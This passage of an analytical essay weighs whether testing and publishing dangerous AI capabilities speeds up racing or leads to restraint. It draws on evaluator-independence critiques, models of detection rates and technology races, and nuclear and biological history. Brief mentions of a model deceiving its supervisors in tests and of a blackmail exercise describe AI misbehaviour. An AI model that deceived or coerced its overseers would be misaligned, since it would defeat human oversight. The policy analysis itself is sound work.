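The same news could have the opposite effect on a company that had feared worse. Managers who had assumed that the rival's model solved 90% of the tasks would be relieved to learn that it solved 70%, and might keep to their schedule. A company that learned it was well ahead could spend more time on testing. The effect therefore depends on how the result compares with what managers expected. Withholding results isn't always safer, because managers who know nothing about a rival may assume the worst.

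Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers tell each other promptly about important alignment problems, meaning cases where a model behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Developers would share much less about dangerous abilities. A company might report only that its model had passed some high threshold, and withhold the details until release.

This complicates the coordinated pauses that Alaga and Schuett proposed. When other companies receive the notice to stop, they also learn that a competitor has reached the dangerous capability first. Companies that trust the scheme will stop, but the rest will have learned how far behind they are.

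### Investors and other people who gain

Christiano's defence of sharing depended on outsiders learning more from a public result than developers do. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks and came to regret working on such tests, accepts that outsiders learn from them but argues that companies, suppliers and investors benefit most, because they can profit from a precise forecast. Ordinary people who use AI every day, it argues, already have a fair idea of what it can do. In January 2026 two partners at Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, used METR's trend in time horizons to argue for betting on long-running agents.

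Speed probably matters too. An investor can act on a chart within weeks, while Amodei put the first government actions at least a year behind the technology. Even if officials and investors learned the same thing from a result, new investment could arrive well before legislation.

The essay also compares METR's trend to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2000 Gordon Moore, a chip-company founder, called it "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies accepted the rate as normal and believed that anyone slower would fall behind, so they invested enough to keep up, and the rate held. If AI companies come to treat a published trend the same way, the trend could speed up progress even though nobody trains on METR's tasks.

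A reader objected that METR published the trend in March 2025, so it could not have influenced models released before then. The reader also thought that AI progress depends on computing power, data and discoveries, not on beliefs about a chart. The reader is right that the trend began for other reasons, but it might not have continued at the same pace without the publicity, which could influence people's decisions to buy computing power. A continued rise would be consistent with either a true forecast or a self-fulfilling one.

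The essay leans towards the view that the chart has increased the risk, but it acknowledges that governments also seem to learn from such evidence. It criticizes only measures of general ability. It praises METR's work on monitorability (how easily people can oversee a model's reasoning) because developers who try to score well on that will build models that are easier to oversee.

### The charge that evaluators serve the companies

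Gabriel Alfour's *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* (2026) makes the harsher objection that outside evaluators depend on the companies they are supposed to check. The companies decide who gets access to a model, when, and under what confidentiality terms. Alfour reports that insiders told him they could not publicly criticise a company without losing access. He also quotes METR's chief executive as saying that confidentiality agreements left METR without formal permission to raise the alarm, and that its work up to that point did not amount to "meaningful oversight". Meanwhile, the companies get free testing and can say that outsiders have examined their models.

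Alfour also objects that evaluators let a company carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. He thinks the company should have to show that its research will not kill everyone, and that evaluation work has drawn money and talented people away from campaigning for such a rule. Alfour himself advises ControlAI, a policy group that campaigns against superintelligence, and his essay recommends it as a better use of the money.

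Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture with Alfour in 2022 according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, seems to hold a similar view. By a listener's account of The Trajectory's interview *Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race*, Leahy said that AI companies use evaluators much as cigarette companies used cancer researchers, to confuse the public about the danger. The comparison fits best when a company cites an outside test as reassurance. But when evaluators publish evidence that a model can break into networks, they are doing something closer to reporting that cigarettes cause cancer.

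One of Alfour's critics replied that the public already carries the burden of proof, because AI companies may do whatever the law does not forbid. The critic noted that American drug companies did not have to prove that their products worked until 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry over a disaster. On this view, evaluators are helping to make stricter laws possible. The critic and some other readers thought Alfour overstated the importance of personal ties between evaluators and company staff, which are hard to avoid in a small field. The critic thought the worry about losing access was a much better argument.

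METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives some support to both sides, because Anthropic could redact important evidence and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so.

### What each route predicts

Nearly all of these arguments predict that measured abilities will rise, and those abilities have also risen for many other reasons. Evidence that only one of the arguments predicts would help tell them apart. For instance, models should do worse on new questions of the same kind if developers trained them on leaked test questions, but should still do well if developers used the test to find and repair real weaknesses.

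| How measurement could do harm | What to expect if it does | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A score shows developers where to improve | Abilities with a popular public test improve faster than similar abilities without one, on new tasks as well as old | Both improve at the same rate |
| A result proves that something is possible and draws investment | New programmes follow surprising results, and their planners give those results as a reason | The plans and budgets came before the results |
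| Developers train on test data | Models do much better on the public tasks than on new ones of equal difficulty | Models do equally well on both |
| Elicitation methods spread | Methods that testers invented turn up in products or in attackers' tools | Testers mostly borrow their methods from developers |
| Rivals cut safety work | Companies shorten testing when a rival turns out to be further ahead than they thought | Companies keep to their testing schedules |
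| People who profit gain evidence | Investors and companies use the results to win more money or looser rules | The results mostly help people who want limits |

The evidence on investment and influence needs the most care, because people often cite a chart to justify a decision they had already made. Sequoia's partners might have backed agents without METR's trend. An investor who turned down agents before seeing a result and funded them afterwards would be stronger evidence.

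Alfour's charge that evaluators serve the companies can be tested separately. If it is true, evaluators should rarely publish findings that a company wanted to keep quiet, and those that do should find it harder to get access to the next model.

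## Two conditional views: binding rules and selective publication

Whether measuring dangerous capabilities leads to restraint may depend on what people do with the results. On one view, results restrain developers only where someone is required to act on them, so the urgent task is to pass binding rules. On another, testers should keep measuring but publish less of what they find.

### Results that nobody has to act on

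In his essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, Anton Leicht supports testing and wants laws to rely on it. But he worries that if testers keep reporting alarming abilities in new models, the press keeps repeating the reports, companies release the models anyway, and nothing terrible happens, everyone will learn that such results call for no response. He concludes that adding more tests to the release process could do harm if nobody is making progress on binding rules.

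Suppose a legislator is 50% confident that testers' alarms are reliable, and takes each alarm to mean a 30% chance of visible harm if the company releases the model. After five models raise alarms and are released without visible harm, the legislator's confidence should fall to about 14%. If the testers had put the chance of harm at only 2% per model, the legislator's confidence would have fallen only to about 47%.

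The testers in this example lose credibility mostly because nobody knows what their alarm means. Leicht thought that if test results showed serious danger now, testers should call for companies to stop. His own view was that the results only showed where the technology was heading, in which case campaigners should not treat them as evidence against the current model. He wanted every evaluation to end with a recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, and to state whether the concern was about this model or later ones. Because this judgement goes beyond what testers measure, he suggested that a neutral body could make it.

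Developers also have less reason to fear alarming results than one might expect. Investors can take a finding that a model can scheme or hack as a sign that the model is clever, and Leicht thought such findings helped OpenAI's claim to be on track for human-level AI. Companies can promote the findings they like through their system cards and the access they give testers. News coverage also favors alarming findings, and a headline about what a model "could" do works almost as well if the model does it 1% of the time as if it does it 50% of the time. Careful work on how often models misbehave therefore earns little reward.

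Testers sometimes have better reasons for wanting dramatic results. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who said the point of the company's blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The exercise was meant to warn people, but sceptics can more easily dismiss a result chosen for its effect on an audience.

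Leicht thought sceptics would still find many results easy to dismiss, because they take the form "the model does X under condition Y". Suppose a model deceives its supervisors after testers tell it to pursue a goal at any cost. People who already worried about deception will take this as evidence that the model can deceive, while everyone else will think it just followed instructions. Legislators would struggle to write a threshold that both groups accept. Opponents can also point out that the same donors often fund both testing groups and the policy groups that want compulsory testing.

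The campaigner Holly Elmore says more bluntly, in an exchange quoted in *I do admit, it’s not obvious developing this is helping?*, that no scientific result will replace advocacy and that findings have to come with policies and enforcement. Jim Babcock replied that experts also need tests to understand their situation. Alfour makes a complaint similar to Elmore's in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, writing that he knows of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, postponed or constrained before release.

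Alfour's critics may be right that existing tests make it easier to write a law, but passing one could still become harder if test results are repeatedly ignored.

### Soares's doubt about acting on bad news

Leicht thought the right rules would solve most of the problem. Nate Soares raised a more fundamental doubt in Cotra's survey, one that applies even to people who want to act on a bad result.

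He expected one of two things to happen when dangerous abilities arrived. In the first, developers might train their models until the warning signs disappeared, or carry on regardless. In the second, they might realise how much trouble they were in, slow down drastically, and look for another route to advanced technology, perhaps giving up the current way of building AI. He wanted people to prepare for the second outcome immediately by putting hard limits on current methods and starting work on alternatives.

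Soares accepted that some knowledge of what models can do is close to necessary. He could imagine tests helping people set sensible limits and check that developers kept to them, but he didn't expect that to be their main use. He also thought there was a good chance that tests would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security.

Written plans for reacting to a bad result now exist, including the coordinated pauses that Alaga and Schuett proposed. But the harder part of Soares's objection is about what happens after the pause. A pause helps if developers can use the time to make the model safe. If nobody knows how to do that, they will have to choose between never resuming and resuming under a lower safety standard, and they can't use a test result to decide which.

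### How competition and uncertainty weaken the tests

A law that stops models above a capability threshold is useful only if testers notice when a model crosses it. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of how often testers would notice.

Bova and colleagues put all dangers on a single scale of severity. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which is high where testers have many good tests. Testers estimate an AI system's danger as the highest level that any of their tests has detected. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never give false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

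If the detection rate is k and the system is d levels past the threshold, the chance that testers have missed the crossing is e^(−kd). On a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and k = 0.5 throughout, this chance is 8% when the system reaches level 10. If the testers cannot afford to build harder tests, so that the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to e^(−(0.5×1 + 0.1×4)), or about 41%. If the threshold itself lies beyond the point where good testing stops, it can be more than 80%.

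Competition lowers the detection rate, especially for the worst dangers, because tests for them suffer most when investment falls. A company gains from releasing first, so it keeps testing short and treats its guess about a rival's release date as a deadline. The early tests keep working for a while, so the estimates look accurate until AI systems become too capable for them. The error then grows quickly, perhaps just after the threshold, when people have come to believe they understand the danger. Even with a good test, staff facing a deadline may dismiss the first warning as a false alarm and spend their remaining time justifying that decision.

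Another problem is that testers have to guess how dangerous the next system will be. If they build tests only around their latest estimate and it is too low, their next estimate will start from the same mistake and the errors will add up. Tests built only around a distant threshold won't detect systems approaching it, so governments will have no time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between the two kinds of test.

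Bova and colleagues assume, based on earlier work on technology races, that competition reduces spending on tests, and then calculate the consequences. Their numbers are illustrative, and they found it hard to work out detection rates for real tests by METR and Apollo Research. The calculation is still useful to people who favour binding rules, because it suggests that a legal threshold needs a testing budget that racing companies don't control. Without such a budget, the law could make people feel safer while many dangerous systems pass the tests.

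### What has changed since Leicht wrote

Leicht observed that no jurisdiction required a new model to achieve particular test results before release, which is still largely true in the United States. The transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois also cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but requiring disclosure is weaker than requiring models to pass tests. No federal law requires a risk evaluation before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a December 2026 proposal to create such a requirement.

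His claim that alarming results had no effect on how companies deployed their models is out of date. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House asked Anthropic in spring 2026 not to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview. Officials seem to have worried that the model's hacking ability would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government.

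The White House had no specific legal power to block the model and no set threshold for doing so, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". So a government can react to a dangerous ability without a binding rule, though no published standard made this reaction predictable.

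This also weakens the strongest version of Leicht's argument about habit, since years of ignored results did not stop officials from taking Mythos seriously. They might have reacted sooner without that history, but this is hard to check. Officials may also respond more to incidents than to tests. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

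Congress may yet create a binding rule. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft Senate bill would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

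Under that wording, courts would have to deal with Leicht's problem of two readings. A test can show that a model is able to break into a power station, but to show that the threat is imminent, the government would probably also need evidence that somebody is likely to try and that the company's safeguards would fail.

None of these changes removes the developers' incentive to publicise dramatic findings. A binding rule might, because a company would hesitate to advertise a result that could keep its product off the market.

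### Publishing less

An official deciding on a release needs to know whether the model is too dangerous and how confident the testers are. A rival's engineers would rather have the test questions, the exact score and the method. Testers may therefore be able to give officials what they need without helping rivals much.

| What testers hold back | What this makes harder | What outsiders can no longer check |
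|---|---|---|
| The tasks | Training on the test, or using it to choose between training recipes | Whether the tasks measure the danger |
| The exact score, so that they report only a crossed threshold | Competing over small gains, or seeing exactly how far ahead a rival is | How fast the ability is growing |
| All results, until some time after release | Rushing to match a rival's unreleased model | Whether the company should have released the model |
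| All results, except from governments | Using the results to plan investments or attacks | Whether the government acted on them |
| Elicitation methods | Copying them into products or attackers' tools | Whether the testers tried hard enough |

Withholding test tasks probably has the fewest drawbacks. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) recommends going further and making tests "double-blind", so that the evaluator can't directly access the model's parameters and the developer can't find out exactly which tests the evaluator runs. Outsiders then have to trust that the tasks are good, but testers can publish a few samples and let an independent expert read the rest. Keeping the tasks secret won't stop a company from improving the underlying ability in other ways.

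Reporting only crossed thresholds has a bigger drawback, because the public gets no warning as models approach one. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and four models in a row score 10%, 30%, 49% and 80%. The public hears "not crossed" three times and then "crossed". Bova and colleagues found the same problem with testing only around a threshold. Testers could reduce it by announcing several thresholds, say at 25%, 50% and 75%. But even a single announcement reveals that the ability is possible, so it could still persuade a hostile government to start a weapons programme.

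Hiding how fast a danger is growing may also weaken a company's own reasons to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that compete to advance a dangerous technology. In its basic version, stopping removes the danger, so a higher level of danger always shortens the race. In one variation, technology that firms have already built stays dangerous after they stop, so their restraint depends on how much risk the next step would add.

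Suppose a firm discounts future profits at 5% a year, and the next step would add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of disaster. The firm values its future at its yearly profit divided by the sum of the discount rate and the risk. If the risk is already 5%, the step would raise that sum from 0.10 to 0.12, so it is worth taking only if it raises profit by more than 20%. If the risk is already 35%, the sum would rise from 0.40 to 0.42, and a profit increase of just over 5% is enough. The firm has less to lose by continuing when the risk is already high. A report that the risk is high may therefore do little to restrain the firm, but evidence that the next step would add a lot of risk might restrain it.

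Delaying publication makes sense when someone can repair the problem. If a model finds flaws in widely used software, withholding the results for a few months gives engineers time to fix the flaws. But if the public learns the results only after the model is released, it is too late to object to the release. Testers can partly address this by telling a regulator immediately and everyone else later.

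Telling only governments blocks the most routes, but it relies on governments wanting restraint. Around the time the White House was asking Anthropic to limit access to Mythos, Transformer reported that the White House was also developing guidance to let government agencies use the model. It also reported that National Security Agency staff were impressed by how fast the model searched for security flaws. An agency that learns privately about a dangerous ability may decide it wants that ability. Song and colleagues suggest more limited sharing, in which a company or country that finds a global risk of criminal misuse warns others so that they can reduce it.

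If testers withhold their elicitation methods, readers can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacks the capability or because the testers did too little to elicit it. Testers could report how many attempts they allowed, what kinds of tools the model had and how long they worked on the set-up. This would give readers some idea of the effort involved without enough detail to reproduce the test.

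Who decides what to withhold also matters. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to avoid accelerating other developers, which fits its commercial interests as well as public safety. Bova and colleagues warn about another kind of selection, in which a developer reports risks only after applying its safeguards. The model then looks safe even if the safeguards are new and nobody knows how well they work.

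One reader of Alfour's essay wanted the opposite kind of selection. The reader argued that people who know little about AI may become complacent when they hear that a model can't yet cause some catastrophe, and will later wish that someone had alarmed them. It might therefore be kinder to share mostly the facts that prompt action, though the reader admitted that this reasoning is a poor basis for decisions. Sharing facts this way would also make Leicht's problem worse, because sceptics would have good reason to discount bad news from testers who publish nothing else.

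Secrecy does much less harm when a binding rule exists. If a regulator sees every result and has to block any model above the threshold, the public needs only enough information to check that the regulator does its job. Without such a rule, much of the pressure on a company comes from public attention, and anything testers withhold reduces that pressure.

### What rivals do when they can see each other

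The case for secrecy also depends on how competitors react when they learn how strong their rivals are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies this with a model of two countries racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology.

Each country has a research capability x, a random number between 0 and some maximum. It then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows it down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The winner deploys the technology, which goes well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both countries equally.

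Winning safely is worth 1 to a country and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the country gets 1 − η, where η ("enmity") is how much the country minds losing. With η = 0.9, a safe win by the rival is worth 0.1, which is not much better than a disaster.

The chance that country i beats country j is

P = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)).

Here m is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how reliably a lead in performance produces a win. Suppose one country's performance is 0.1 higher than the other's. If m = 0, luck decides the winner and each country has a 50% chance. The leader's chance rises to about 65% at m = 6 and to more than 99% at m = 50.

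When capabilities are hidden, each country knows only its own. A weak country suspects that it is behind and cuts safety to stay in the race, while a strong one expects to be ahead and can be more careful. Most of the danger comes from weak countries that win. When capabilities are public, a weak country can see that it won't catch a much stronger rival, so both have less reason to cut safety. The danger then comes from countries that see they are nearly level, because a small cut in safety could decide the race.

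Hidden capabilities are more dangerous in less decisive races. Luck matters more in these races, so even countries that know they are level gain little from cutting corners, and they quickly become safer as decisiveness falls. Countries that can't see each other's capabilities become safer more slowly, and a weak one may still take risks against a rival it wrongly believes is within reach. In a highly decisive race with strong enmity, public capabilities are more dangerous, because a tiny lead is worth almost any risk to countries that know they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with η = 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the switch comes at m = 6. When m is close to 0, the race is safe whether capabilities are hidden or public.

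In the most extreme case, the better performer always wins. When capabilities are public, a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9 and a lead of 0.45, the leader chooses 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster.

If the leader set its safety above 0.5, the other country would have a reason to cut its own safety and overtake it. For example, if the leader chose 0.8, the other country could win by setting its safety just below 0.35. Winning would then be worth almost 0.35 to that country, compared with 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for losing. When the leader chooses 0.5, the other country has to go below 0.05 to win. Winning is then worth less than 0.05, and losing is worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it has no reason to try. If the lead shrinks to 0.09, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. With a lead of 0.9 or more, the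 leader can be completely safe.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the race is often safer, and never more dangerous, when countries don't know even their own capability than when each knows only its own. This is a weaker argument against companies testing their own AI systems than it appears, because "capability" in the paper's model means strength in research, and each country already knows how likely its choices are to cause a disaster. Real developers often don't know that, and a major reason to run dangerous capability evaluations is to find out. The model is therefore a better guide to how widely to share results than to whether to test at all.

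### Which kind of race AI development is

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive in a new field, where nobody knows which ideas will work, than when a technology builds on an existing one. In their plain-language summary, they note that leading AI companies regularly published capability results and still invested significantly in safety. They attribute this to the fact that competitors who know the race is close won't cut corners on safety if progress is even moderately uncertain.

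AI development has probably become more decisive since then. The 2023 paper cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, and it warned that hype about rapid, certain progress could itself make a race more dangerous. Developers now build each model on the last, and Amodei says AI systems are doing much of the work to speed up that process. A small lead in automated research may grow if it helps a company build its next model sooner.

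Selling AI products is a less decisive contest, because a company in second place can still find plenty of customers. Enmity between companies can also be lower than their rivalry suggests. Transformer reported that Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic in spring 2026, so Google stands to gain when a competitor does well. In the extreme case above, a leader with a 0.09 lead would triple its safety level, from 0.1 to 0.3, if η fell from 0.9 to 0.3. Governments may see their own race differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Wall Street Journal that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over", which implies an η close to 1.

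The best publication policy may therefore differ by ability. Knowing how well a rival's model answers questions about dangerous viruses gives a company little reason to rush, because a small lead gains it nothing. Publishing an exact comparison of how well the leading companies' models do AI research is much riskier, because the companies may be close and a lead may compound. For that ability, there is a good case for giving a regulator the full results and telling the public only which thresholds were crossed.

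But companies can test one another's released models, so secrecy would mostly protect results about internal models. Those are also the models that a rival is most likely to wrongly believe are ahead of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any single model of a race, including their own. Their model compares full knowledge of a rival with none, while a threshold report gives partial knowledge, which could either reassure a company that had feared worse or lead it to conclude that the race is close.

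## What measurements of earlier hazardous technologies led to

Physicists argued over whether to publish a dangerous measurement of uranium more than eighty years before anyone tested an AI model for dangerous abilities. Other scientists have since measured nuclear fallout, germ weapons and a deadly influenza virus. Some of these measurements helped to start weapons programmes and others were followed by limits on such programmes, though historians disagree about how much the measurements contributed.

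### Neutrons from uranium

At the end of 1938, scientists learned that a uranium nucleus can split and release energy when a neutron strikes it. If each split also released enough new neutrons, those could split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. A chain reaction grows if n × p is more than 1, where n is the number of neutrons released per split and p is the share of them that split another nucleus. More than half the neutrons have to split another nucleus if n is 2, but about 29% is enough if n is 3.5.

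The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

Szilard nearly got physicists to agree to withhold their results in 1939, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In March, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published the finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working at Columbia University, had found the same thing independently and estimated about two neutrons per split. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to hold their papers back. Leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold future results, and the editor of the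 main American physics journal joined in. On 31 March, a friend of Szilard's cabled Paris to ask whether Joliot would wait too.

Joliot refused, and on 7 April his group submitted an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, which *Nature* published on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

The French had several reasons for publishing. They believed in open science, and they thought a bomb was many years away. They also hoped to develop nuclear power, and might have had trouble raising money if somebody else published first. A press release had also wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced the discovery. The American government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, instead gives a letter in an American journal as the reason. Joliot's correspondence with Szilard shows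 that he accepted the principle of a pact, but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory that might take up the question. AI companies gave much the same reason for ignoring the 2023 letter that asked them to pause.

The French team also believed that scientists everywhere were racing to make this measurement. According to Weart, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, which required ingenuity and a powerful radioactive source. Withholding the result might therefore have delayed others longer than Joliot supposed.

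Governments heard about the French paper within weeks. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn officials and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper prompted official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

Scholars still dispute what Germany did with this research. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that Germany never started a bomb programme, only a study of what nuclear energy might offer. They estimate that the study cost about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. The historian Mark Walker thinks the German scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Both sides agree that the Nazi state never attempted the huge industrial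 effort a bomb required. The British work went further and helped persuade the United States to build a bomb.

American officials had the same measurement that prompted urgent letters in another country, but they did very little. Szilard writes in *Reminiscences* that he had assumed people would take an interest once physicists had shown that uranium releases neutrons, "but I was wrong". At a government meeting in October 1939, an Army colonel explained at length that morale, not weapons, wins wars. A colleague of Szilard's replied that the Army's budget could then perhaps be cut, and the colonel gave way on the $2,000 they wanted for graphite. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the following spring.

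### The graphite secret

Szilard succeeded in keeping the next important measurement secret. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite was far easier to get than the main alternative, heavy water. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon, which graphite is made of, absorbs neutrons, and got 3.0 millibarns. A lower figure means fewer lost neutrons, and this one was very good news for anyone building a reactor. When Szilard suggested keeping it quiet, Fermi lost his temper, but the head of the physics department sided with Szilard and Fermi did not publish.

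Weart thought that keeping Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in graphite secret might have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme relied on heavy water from Norway, and *Piles of piles* (2020) describes how Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly disrupted the supply. On this account, the Germans would have recognised their mistake if they had seen Fermi's figure.

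*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives a different account, based on the German reports. Bothe measured 9.2 millibarns for the best graphite German industry made and calculated 7.5 for pure carbon. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could work only if the value was no higher than 7.8. Using modern data, Park and colleagues correct the values to about 7.7 for the graphite and about 3.2 for pure carbon. Boron in the graphite accounted for most of the difference, and another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found it within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron and judged purer carbon "practically impossible" to produce.

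American graphite was better mainly because a Pennsylvania oil company happened to make unusually pure coke, the raw material for graphite. Germany's best graphite manufacturer had imported American coke until shipments stopped in January 1940. Fermi's 3.0 also owed much to luck, since errors in his method had lowered it, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German theorist, had already guessed 3.0. Publishing Fermi's result would have supported that guess and suggested that Bothe's graphite was impure, but it could not have given Germany purer coke.

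The order of events is still unclear. Popp and colleagues date the German army's choice of heavy water to May 1940, but they also say the choice relied on Bothe's test, which came eight months later. They agree with Park and colleagues that the choice was sensible. Secrecy about graphite therefore probably had less effect in Germany than Weart believed. It may have had more effect elsewhere, because Soviet, French and British scientists also neglected carbon and did not all face Germany's shortages.

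The Germans may have learned more from a paper that was published. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley reported that uranium struck by neutrons turns into a new element, neptunium, without noticing what this meant for weapons. According to Popp and colleagues, German scientists could see from the paper that a reactor would produce element 94, now called plutonium, which might serve as bomb material. Popp and colleagues think that if Germany had begun an aggressive programme by about then, it could conceivably have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944. Germany began no such programme, and it had no working cyclotron, the machine physicists needed to make the first samples of plutonium.

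Scientists as far away as Britain protested at the Berkeley paper, and the fall of France added to their concern. Within weeks, Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, had persuaded American journals to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee withheld the sensitive ones, with no government involvement. APS News (2024) describes two of the withheld papers, which reported the making of plutonium. Berkeley scientists submitted the first in January 1941, but it did not appear in print until 1946.

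Withholding research also revealed information. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from American journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

### Fallout in children's teeth

Measurements of fallout tracked harm that had already begun. Atmospheric nuclear tests spread strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in bone as if it were calcium. In 1957 three scientists argued that every human being probably contained it, and their study caused widespread concern, according to Environment & Society Portal's *Strontium 90*. Researchers and volunteers in St. Louis then began collecting baby teeth. They gathered over 300,000, according to *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (2023), and found that strontium-90 rose while the tests continued.

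In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A physician from the tooth study testified to the Senate in favour of the treaty. In his *Televised Address on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), President Kennedy spoke of children "with cancer in their bones" and listed fallout among several reasons for the treaty, alongside national security and lower tension between the great powers.

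The baby tooth survey's influence on nuclear testing is easy to overstate. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. That finding can't have influenced the 1963 test ban treaty, because those children didn't lose their baby teeth until years later. The Missouri Encyclopedia gives a figure that campaigners did have in 1963, a thirty-fold rise since 1951. President Eisenhower announced an earlier halt in testing in August 1958, before the survey began, although the encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably contributed to it.

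Kennedy also wanted a treaty for other reasons. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that he spoke of halting the arms race when he announced new talks in June 1963. According to Higuchi's *Political Fallout*, the treaty was also meant to stop the contamination, a purpose people tend to forget. In Higuchi's view, measurements alone did not make fallout unacceptable. People fought for years over how uncertain the science was, how much harm was tolerable and what governments should do. The governments running the tests often suppressed what they knew, according to New Books Network's *Toshihiro Higuchi, "Political Fallout"*.

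The treaty addressed the fallout that scientists had measured. Strontium-90 in teeth fell sharply once the large atmospheric tests stopped, although France and China continued testing in the atmosphere. The June announcement had referred to a comprehensive ban, but the two sides could not agree on inspections to catch underground tests. So all three governments moved their testing underground, where each eventually set off more bombs than it ever had in the air, and they kept improving their weapons.

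### Germ weapons that worked

The United States also measured the effects of its own biological weapons. In 1965, near Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, military aircraft released the bacteria that cause tularemia and Q fever upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys. In a 1968 trial at another atoll, the military released a bacterial toxin from a jet, and its analysts calculated that a single weapon could cause casualties over about 2,400 square kilometres. The results were secret, known only to officials and a few advisers.

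In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the stockpile. He extended the renunciation to toxins the following February. An international treaty banning the weapons opened for signature in 1972.

The United States gave up biological weapons soon after its own tests had shown that they worked, and there are at least three explanations. In public, Nixon stressed that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and many officials doubted that commanders would ever want them when they had nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, put more weight on the danger of showing other countries how useful a cheap weapon of mass destruction could be. The third explanation is political. Nixon had good reason to want a popular gesture on arms control, because he was under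 attack for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and an Army nerve-gas test had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968.

The trials are most important to the second explanation. If the weapons had failed, it would have mattered little whether a rival had them. But it is hard to say how much the trials contributed, because Meselson's argument did not depend on the latest test data and the public never saw the results.

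The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built a much larger programme. A senior scientist who later defected said that his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about ending their own. Measurement may have helped to restrain the United States, but it gave the Soviet Union no reason to believe that the Americans had stopped.

### A flu virus that spread through the air

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. To find out whether it could, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, each altered the virus and tested it in ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both altered viruses spread between ferrets through the air. In Fouchier's experiment, as few as five mutations seemed to be enough, although none of the ferrets that caught the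 virus through the air died.

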